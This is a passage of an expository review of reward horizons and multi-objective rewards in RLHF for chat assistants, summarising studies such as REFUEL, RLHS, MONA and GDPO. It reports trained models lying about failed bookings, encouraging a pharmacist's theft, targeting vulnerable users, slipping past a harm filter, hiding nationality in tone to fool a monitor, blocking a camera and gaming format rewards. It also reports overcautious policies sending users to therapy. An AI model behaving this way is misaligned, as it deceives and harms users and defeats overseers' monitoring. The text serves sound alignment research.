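Another baseline suggests that ignoring consequences is not the only problem with labelling single replies. The team continued each of the two replies to the end of the lesson, had the judge compare the finished lessons, and used the result to label the single replies. The resulting policy beat the first baseline in only 48.5% of comparisons, this time with a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, as the judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because they reflect how the old policy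 finishes the lesson. The labels also compare only replies at the same point in one lesson, so they can't show whether the lesson should have taken another path. With the same judge, conversation-level RLHF won about 60% of comparisons against each baseline, but the results varied by five or six percentage points between training runs.

No people took part, and Gemini's instructions described a good lesson by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clarity, enthusiasm and participation. The win rates therefore reflect how highly a language model rated the lessons more than how much a student would have learned.

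In a second simulation, Car Dealer, a salesperson tries to get the highest price from a customer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the sale price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 after learning only from comparisons between pairs of conversations. When the algorithms had to learn from a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and conversation-level RLHF reached 53.2. These results show that comparisons of whole conversations can be nearly as useful for training as the price itself. The experiment had no single-turn baseline, so it does not show that conversation-level feedback is better than feedback on single replies.

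### One label for many replies

That result bears on the main objection to conversation-level rewards, that one label gives very little information about any particular reply. Choosing between two ten-turn conversations gives at most one bit of information about 20 replies, whereas choosing between two replies at each of ten turns gives up to ten bits about the same number. Anderson and colleagues, who want longer horizons, concede that feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the horizon grows, and that training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

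MTPO's critic turns the final comparison into a separate signal for each turn, but critics take extra compute and are imperfect. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced REFUEL, a method that doesn't need a critic. The policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn and writes two different replies there. It then continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model scores each one. The conversations are identical before the chosen turn, so nothing earlier can explain a difference in their final scores. Later turns add some luck, because the simulated user may happen to respond better in one conversation, but this averages out over many pairs.

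REFUEL adjusts the policy so that the following equation holds as closely as possible, measured by squared error:

(1/η) · [log(π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) − log(π_new(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x))] = r(conversation with y) − r(conversation with y′)

Suppose the two replies y and y′ were equally likely, their conversations scored 0.8 and 0.3, and η is 1. The new policy should then make y about 1.65 times as likely as y′, a split of 62% to 38%. The subtraction on the left cancels the sum over all possible replies, so REFUEL needs no critic to estimate that sum.

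The researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the simulated user. Conversations had at most five turns. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with those of the original model on 500 test prompts, where 50% would mean no improvement. Two differences from ordinary training could matter: the policy learns from its own conversations instead of recorded ones, and it learns at every turn from the final score. Baselines with a similar update rule allow us to separate them:

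| Average win rate over five turns | Only the last reply trained | Every turn trained on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue history from a dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The policy's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change added between two and three points. The methods differed more over the course of a conversation than the averages show. The baseline in the top left won 60.0% of comparisons at turn one but only 48.4% at turn five, so by then it was no better than the untrained model. REFUEL's win rate rose from 55.2% to 58.6% over the same turns. It also scored three to four points higher than the 70-billion-parameter model at turns four and five, though with 500 prompts a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The larger model was still better on average.

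In another experiment, the user's questions came from a dataset and stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset, against 73.4% for training only the last reply of the policy's own conversations. Its replies could not draw better information out of the user, so the gain perhaps came from building better on its own earlier answers. Training every turn on recorded histories had a win rate of only 34.4%. A longer horizon can evidently do harm if the policy is trained on conversations unlike its own.

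Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, gives each reply its own score by simulating what happens next. A language model plays the user for up to two more turns, three times over, and the reply receives the average score of the resulting conversations:

score = task success − length penalty + engagement

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens up to a maximum of 1, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Looking only two turns ahead reduces computation, but the score then leaves out anything that happens later. For the counselling assistant, the reply at turn three would get its score at turn five, long before the user decides whether to call her doctor.

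The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on simulated conversations that averaged about five turns. On difficult maths problems, the best version gave the right answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. Its code passed tests 13.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% and 11.0%. On a writing task, its interactivity rating rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, but this is weaker evidence because the training reward included a similar rating. The most informative test changed only how many future turns were simulated and kept the components of the reward the same. Training on scores that included future turns produced better documents than training on scores for the immediate reply.

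Rewarding future turns also made CollabLLM less likely to guess what an ambiguous question meant, but more likely to ask for clarification it didn't need. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. When the question was already clear, it still asked in 28% of cases, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants, in conversations of at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between turns six and nine, while CollabLLM's rose. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Unusually, the study used real people, but it didn't include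 a model trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the longer horizon and how much from the extra training.

These experiments answer the objection only for fairly short conversations. Conversations lasted five turns in REFUEL, about five in CollabLLM's training and at least eight when CollabLLM talked with people, and 10 to 15 in Education Dialogue. The repeated reassurance that Anderson and colleagues describe takes place over weeks.

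### Feedback after the consequences

Rewarding whole conversations can still be short-sighted if raters score them before seeing the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the value of advice often depends on what the user does with it. Raters who judge straight after the conversation have to predict the consequences, and the assistant's claims influence their predictions. The assistant can then earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic.

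They distinguish two ways of estimating the user's benefit, U:

foresight value = the average of U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = the average of U, given a simulation of the world that does not depend on the assistant's claims

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), is meant to optimise the second. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, then a language model simulates the outcome. The rater chooses the better of two interactions only after this simulation. The assistant's claims can still affect what the user buys, but not whether the product works as promised.

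In the main test, a shopping assistant helped a customer choose among three products. Only the assistant could see the table of their features. Buying nothing gave the customer a benefit of 0, and buying an unsuitable product gave −1. Buying a suitable one gave the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and provided 10,000 comparisons for training.

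When customers gave feedback before learning the outcome, their satisfaction rose throughout training, but the benefit to them fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the assistant falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three models had that resolution. When customers saw the outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the assistant said that none of the televisions was suitable. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a study with people, training on this hindsight feedback also improved outcomes and participants' satisfaction.

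This is overoptimisation in the strict sense, and it can occur even when the reward covers the whole conversation, as the harmful feedback did here because it came at the end of the interaction. Scoring more turns would not have helped, because the customer found out about the television only after the conversation ended.

Simulating consequences is easy when a table lists the features of every product. For the user who has stopped taking her antidepressants, a simulation would have to predict withdrawal symptoms and the risk of relapse. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulation can still be useful because the assistant cannot influence its errors. But the assistant can still influence the user's decisions, so if the simulation wrongly predicted that stopping medication usually goes well, training would favour an assistant that encouraged people to stop.

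### Training for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose the longest horizon. They argue that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them as a coach would. Follow-up questions days or weeks later would measure regret, progress towards goals and similar outcomes.

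The paper reports no experiment, but it describes three possible training signals. The one that needs the fewest resources is a score for single replies, based on habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these habits predict better outcomes. The signal that needs the most resources compares whole conversations by how people later feel about the results.

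A middle option is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. A reply that raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 40% to 55% would get a bonus of 0.15 immediately, without waiting weeks for the result. This also addresses the objection that one label gives little information about each reply. With a technique called potential-based shaping, the bonuses can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, provided the prediction resets to zero when the conversation ends. The bonuses then add up to the same total for a given starting point, whatever the assistant writes. The reward at the end still has to include the real outcome, and someone has to decide which outcomes count.

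Critics could object that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure, and that following people's lives for weeks invades their privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and propose collecting as little data as possible, with consent. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which may affect people's lives just as much without anyone checking. An assistant trained to know what is good for people could also become paternalistic, so they propose making the mode voluntary, having the assistant explain why it disagrees, and letting the user overrule it. However, the people who may most need this mode are those who mainly want reassurance, and they might never switch it on.

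## The case that longer horizons reward manipulating the user

Once a user's later reactions count towards the reward for a reply, a policy can increase its reward by changing the user. If only the counselling assistant's reply at turn three counts, its effect on the user's judgement at turn eight does not affect the reward. If her thanks at turn eight also count, the assistant gains by getting her to call her doctor, but also by making her depend on its reassurance, because a dependent user will probably keep thanking it. People who hold this view can accept that conversation-level rewards encourage useful planning, but they object that the same rewards encourage manipulation.

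### Why the horizon cannot separate the two

Invented scores for two short conversations illustrate the problem. In the first, the user's request is ambiguous, and the assistant can ask what she means or guess. In the second, she wants help with a decision, and the assistant can give plain advice or encourage her to consult it on every decision.

| Reply at turn one | Turn one | Turn two | Turn three | Total |
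|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Reply that fosters dependence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Plain advice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

On the first turn alone, the guess beats the clarifying question, and the plain advice beats the reply that fosters dependence. Over two or three turns, the clarifying question wins, but so does the reply that fosters dependence.

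Discounting, a common compromise, multiplies the next turn's score by a number γ between 0 and 1 and the score after that by γ². In both conversations, the reply with the better later scores has the higher total if γ + γ² exceeds 0.5, or γ is above about 0.37. No horizon or discount selects both the clarifying question and the plain advice.

The two thresholds would differ with other numbers, but a developer could not rely on the difference. The scores record how pleased the user is at each turn, but not why. She is pleased after the clarifying question because she got what she needed, whereas after the reply that fosters dependence, she may score similar advice higher because she has come to rely on the assistant.

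### When the assistant can change what the user wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in mathematical form. The usual decision process has one fixed reward function. They replace it with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ as well as the state of the conversation. If the person judges each step as it happens, the total reward is:

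R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure earns +100. The loss and the gain cancel out over two steps, so over any longer horizon the best policy is to convert him.

By Bob's original preferences, the system should never show him this material, but by his new ones, it always should. Carroll and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the mathematics which preferences should count. The same numbers would also fit a teacher who makes a reluctant pupil read until the pupil loves books, and most people would approve of that.

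They also prove a more general result for a simple case in which the person has two possible states of mind and cannot reverse a change from one to the other. If influencing the person yields a higher long-run average reward than leaving them alone, every optimal policy will influence them once the horizon is long enough.

A longer horizon can also remove a reason to manipulate people. Clickbait earns a click immediately but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system optimised over a longer horizon may avoid clickbait that a system optimised one step ahead would choose. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Whether a longer horizon encourages or discourages manipulation therefore depends on whether the harm eventually lowers the reward. Bob's conversion never lowers the reward, because he is happy with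 the result.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and found that each one either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. If everything is judged by the user's initial preferences, a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Judging by the user's final preferences rewards whatever wins the user over. The most cautious rule permits a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having the system do nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that standard.

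### Training on simulated approval

Carroll's examples show which policies would earn the most, but a language model might never find them in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it would. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users in four settings:

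| Setting | Assistant turns | What earned high ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie that it had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | 2 | Taking a risky action, which then went well | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the action |
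| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the policy never saw the same one twice in a run. In each training round, the policy held thousands of conversations, and a model playing the user rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They then updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, and used the updated policy in the next round.

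Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as a temporary loan. The team found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

Real users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers made most users in therapy talk give good ratings to good advice. A vulnerable minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage them and to behave appropriately with almost everyone else. It learned whom to target even faster when the only difference between the groups was that vulnerable users liked red and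 the others liked blue.

A developer who checked average behaviour would probably miss this. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

The team tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, where they made up 75% of the total in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

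They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to suggest that the user might not want to go. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deceptive. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful after training on the borderline cases that remained. This suggests that removing the worst examples is not enough if slightly worse replies still get higher ratings than slightly better ones.

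### What such short conversations can show

The conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two turns. In therapy talk and political questions, the user never reacts to a second reply, so the policy learned to exploit users over a single-turn horizon. The results are strong evidence that training on users' approval can reward manipulation, but much weaker evidence that a longer horizon makes it worse.

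Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long horizons improve. The prediction is reasonable, but their experiments don't support it yet.

They also say the feedback can be exploited partly because users are short-sighted, a problem hindsight feedback is meant to solve. The pharmacist would presumably rate the encouragement lower after losing her job, so supporters of longer horizons could cite the same experiment.

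The action advice setting comes closest to showing how longer horizons could reward manipulation, because the first reply influences what the user does, and the result affects how the user rates the next reply. But the researchers concede that this setting is unrealistic, because the harmful action reliably leads to a good experience and higher ratings. The booking assistance setting is also artificial, since the booking tool always fails.

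A broader objection is that no real people took part. The model playing the user rated harmful advice highly partly because of how the researchers had set it up. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often, and that their conclusion needs only a small minority of real users to rate harmful advice this way. Given the 2% result, this is a good answer to the objection that most users are more sensible, but the result doesn't show how many real users are vulnerable or whether they give such consistent signals.

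One of their follow-up tests does suggest that longer conversations carry a separate risk, because extra turns can help a policy find the people it can exploit, whatever the horizon of its reward. When half the users were vulnerable but their opening messages gave only subtle signs of it, the policy had difficulty identifying them in one turn but not in two. In another version, both groups had identical opening messages, so the policy could only tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

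### Rewarding engagement with real users

Companies have also used the reactions of real people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained reward models on records of what users did after each reply. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, and another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one. The app then used a reward model to pick the best of four possible replies to each message, a method called best-of-n sampling.

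With this kind of selection, conversations became up to 70% longer. A separate test followed new users for 30 days and compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

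The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so improving one measure of engagement doesn't always improve another to the same degree. Neither conversation length nor return rate measures whether people benefited. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer because they enjoy it, but a user who had become dependent on a chatbot would also talk for longer and come back more often.

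Some behaviour associated with long conversations is worrying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes apps that respond to a goodbye with lines such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing..." The first finding is a correlation, since people already attached to a chatbot may both write romantic messages and stay longer. Still, a reward model fitted to conversation length would learn from such correlations whether or not they were causal.

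The Chai study is therefore good evidence that selecting for engagement changes what real people do, but it provides little evidence about manipulation. The researchers did not measure harm. They also chose among the replies of a fixed model instead of training it, which limited how far its behaviour could change. In most tests, their reward model predicted only one or two user messages ahead, and requiring more messages brought no further benefit.

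When Meta trained a model on real users' reactions to single replies, it learned almost the opposite habit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a message. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly optimised model received 28% more of these reactions, though still only on a little over one in a thousand replies.

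This model also started saying goodbye for no reason. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues explain that people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the reward model had learned to associate farewells with approval. A reward for keeping the conversation going would have penalised these farewells. The form of exploitation depends on which user reaction the developer rewards, as well as on the reward's time horizon.

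### Letting an overseer do the planning

Scoring single replies discourages useful questions, while adding up later reactions can encourage manipulation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to avoid both. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives the policy no credit for later rewards. Instead, an overseer (a person or another model) estimates how useful each action will be for what follows, and this estimate becomes part of the immediate reward:

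Ordinary reinforcement learning: maximise reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: maximise reward now + the overseer's approval now

The overseer must judge the action without seeing its consequences. Suppose an overseer adds 0.5 to the score of the clarifying question in the first conversation, because the answer will obviously be useful, and nothing to the other three replies. The question then beats the guess, 0.9 to 0.6, and plain advice beats the reply that fosters dependence, 0.7 to 0.6. The overseer can prevent the second reply from winning without recognising the dependence, as long as it sees no reason to give that reply extra credit.

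MONA works here only because plain advice scores higher at turn one. If, from the start, the user preferred the reply that fosters dependence, that reply would win under MONA too. Farquhar and colleagues say the method cannot prevent single-step reward hacking, such as sycophancy. It would therefore not prevent the harmful encouragement in therapy talk, where there was only one step.

They tested MONA on three tasks that require at least two steps to cheat, and gave ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards for comparison.

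In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that almost any program could pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA training gave a lower reward but better programs.

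The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote the application to remove the nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and with suspicion when the applicant was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

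The third was a small grid world in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, it needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

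In a further experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation. A frozen copy of the model completed the task, and the result served as the approval. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue against feedback based on simulated outcomes, which Liang and colleagues had used to stop a shopping assistant from misleading its customers. The two results are compatible, because seeing the outcome helps only if it reveals the harm. Customers who saw the outcome could tell that the assistant had misled them, but the outcome of the loan decision didn't reveal that the model had used nationality.

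A policy trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward, and it will miss good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they judged that reward hacking still did limited harm and that developers could usually detect it.

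The method also depends on having a good overseer. In the grid world, the overseer's approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, and no such policy exists for counselling. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that policy with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and cheating behaviour. In the original project's data for a neural network agent, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs through the task after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did what was intended in 99.9% of runs. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did what was intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have been too poorly trained to cheat.

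## The case that adding competing objectives into one score causes the failure

An overseer who judges each reply still has to weigh comfort against truthfulness and safety before giving it a single score. Some researchers think training goes wrong at this step. They argue that even if every component score is accurate and covers the right number of turns, adding the scores lets the policy offset a loss on a difficult goal with a gain on an easy one.

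### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured such a conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse one.

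The team trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, as did models trained only on harmlessness at picking the more helpful one. Training on one goal alone therefore taught the model to prefer replies that were worse on the other. When someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful.

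Mixing the data mostly solved this problem, at least for large reward models. When the team gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. A single score can evidently represent both goals if the reward model can distinguish ordinary requests from harmful ones.

The conflict returned when the team trained policies. Many early policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness and underoptimised for helpfulness. To avoid harm, a policy only has to recognise a risky request and refuse it, which is easier to learn than giving useful help. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

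Their data may also have contributed. Workers trying to provoke harm always continued with the more harmful reply, so the reward model had few examples of an assistant handling such a conversation well after the first turn. It learned to penalise harmful replies but not to favour replies that might talk someone out of a harmful plan.

### What a weighted sum can select

A weighted sum can also fail when the scores are perfect and the training algorithm always finds the best policy. Suppose a developer can choose between three counselling policies, with a weight of w for comfort and 1 − w for truthfulness:

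| Policy | Comfort | Truthfulness | Weighted sum | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only comforts | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Only states facts | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| Does some of both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For any weight w, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never has the highest combined score. If it scored 0.55 on both goals, it would have the highest combined score for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

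A weighted sum is adequate if only the average scores matter, but not if every conversation should meet both goals, as a counselling developer would presumably want. Tossing a coin before each conversation to choose between the two extreme policies gives an average of 0.5 on both goals, which is better than the balanced policy's 0.45. But half the users would then get only comfort and the other half only the truth.

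Setting a minimum for average truthfulness doesn't help either. If the minimum is 0.45, a policy can state facts in 45% of conversations and comfort the user in the other 55%. Its average comfort is then 0.55, so it still beats the balanced policy. Scoring each conversation by the lower of its two scores does select the balanced policy, but then improving the higher score doesn't change the result.

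### When easy rewards crowd out hard ones

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that adding rewards together can cause reward hacking. They used GRPO to train language models on mathematics problems with three rewards: one for a correct answer, one for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked blocks, and one for length. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000. Fixed rules computed all three rewards, so there was no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

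When correctness and format have equal weight, a correct answer in the wrong format can get the same total reward as a wrong answer in the right format. The policy is trained only on this total, which doesn't show which goal it met. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy then improves on whichever goals are easiest.

In the diagnostic run, the average summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earn two points, whereas a correct answer that breaks the format and length rules earns one.

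Recovery then becomes difficult because GRPO compared eight replies to each problem, and the accuracy reward affects the comparison only if some are correct and others are not. If every problem were equally hard, about 9% of the groups of eight would have had no correct reply at step 35, and about 47% at step 40.

However, a short, tidy and correct answer earns three points, more than any shortcut. The sum still ranks the best kind of answer highest, unlike in the example with three counselling policies, so part of the problem is that training fails to reach it. The drop in accuracy also depends on the algorithm. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 55.9% accuracy on three sets of test problems. With equal weights, GRPO reduced this to 37.5%, but PPO reduced it only to 54.3%. PPO may have optimised the easy rewards less, since it raised format compliance to only 53%, compared with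 94% for GRPO.

Yuan and colleagues propose changing the weights during training, a method they call adaptive multi-reward projection. It gives each reward a priority:

priority = shortfall × volatility × lack of progress

The shortfall is log(1 + e^(k(m − μ))), where μ is the recent average of this reward, m is the mean of these averages across all rewards, and k is 5 in the mathematics runs. The shortfall is large for a reward that lags behind the others. The volatility factor is larger for rewards that vary a lot, and the last factor is larger for rewards that have stopped improving or are falling. The method then scales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

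Suppose accuracy averages 0.3, format and length average 0.9, and the other two factors are the same for all three rewards. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.32, and format and length get about 0.34 each. A short, well-formatted, wrong answer now scores 0.68, while a correct answer that fails on format and length scores 2.32.

The team tested the method on three tasks. The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

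| Task and measure | Before training | Fixed equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| Mathematics: format | 25.6 | 94.4 | 70.2 |
| Answers with citations: correctness | 37.1 | 38.4 | 43.7 |
| Answers with citations: citation quality | 48.4 | 63.7 | 74.6 |
| Open-ended replies: average of helpfulness, correctness and coherence | 57.9 | 78.9 | 79.5 |

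In mathematics, adaptive weights gave much higher accuracy than fixed weights but lower format compliance. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, so the model more often reached the token limit before finishing its answer. The average of accuracy, format and length was higher with fixed weights, at 75.4 compared with 66.8. Adaptive weights are better only if accuracy matters more than format. Few people would dispute that it does in mathematics, but they might well disagree about how much comfort a counsellor should give up for truthfulness.

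Fixed weights did not harm every model. The accuracy of a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, rose from 8.5% to 15.9% with fixed weights and to 18.6% with adaptive weights, and its format scores were about 97 with both.

The citation task also produced a shortcut. The answer to one question was "Rob Davies", and the passages supplied to the model contained his name. The model cited the right document but wrote a fluent description of a government department that did not mention him.

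Adaptive weights added only about half a point for each of the two models tested on open-ended replies, the closest of the three tasks to ordinary chat. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the close correlation between helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which left little imbalance to fix. The same learned reward model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so we can't tell whether people would notice any improvement. Comfort and safety may conflict much more sharply, but the team did not test strongly conflicting goals or safety rewards. Most of their results come from single training runs.

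### How GRPO hides differences between replies

GRPO loses information partly because it adds the rewards before normalising them. To normalise, it divides the distance between each reply's total reward and the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. A final rescaling over the whole batch keeps the size of the updates stable.

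The difference is visible with two replies and two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. Before the final rescaling, the advantages are:

| Total rewards of the two replies | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 1, each for a different goal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives a reply that meets both goals no larger an advantage than one that meets a single goal, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage. But when each reply meets a different goal and the weights are equal, the advantages cancel under GDPO too. GDPO's separate normalisation preserves more information about how much better a reply is, but it does not resolve a conflict between goals.

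Liu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, compared GDPO with GRPO over five runs each on a task that required calling software tools. A model of 1.5 billion parameters trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8% and produced the correct format in 80.7% of cases, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Other teams have since used GDPO to train a search agent (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026) and a system that improves prompts for image generators (*APE*, 2026).

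In a mathematics experiment, the model earned one reward for correct answers and another for keeping them under 4,000 tokens. With both GDPO and GRPO, it reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO, whereas under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. GDPO helped the model recover from pursuing the easy length reward but did not stop it from doing so. Yuan and colleagues' tests support this. With fixed equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had an accuracy of 52.5% after GDPO, much better than after GRPO but still lower than before training.

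Liu and colleagues tried giving the easy reward, length, less weight in a model of 7 billion parameters. Halving the weight barely changed how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, this raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

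A counselling reward could use the same idea by counting comfort only when a reply's safety score is at least, say, 0.6. With weights of 0.6 for comfort and 0.2 each for truthfulness and safety, congratulating the user on stopping her medication scored 0.68, while asking about her doctor scored 0.62. The congratulation has a safety score of only 0.4, so its comfort score would not count and its total would fall to 0.14.

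### Limits in place of weights

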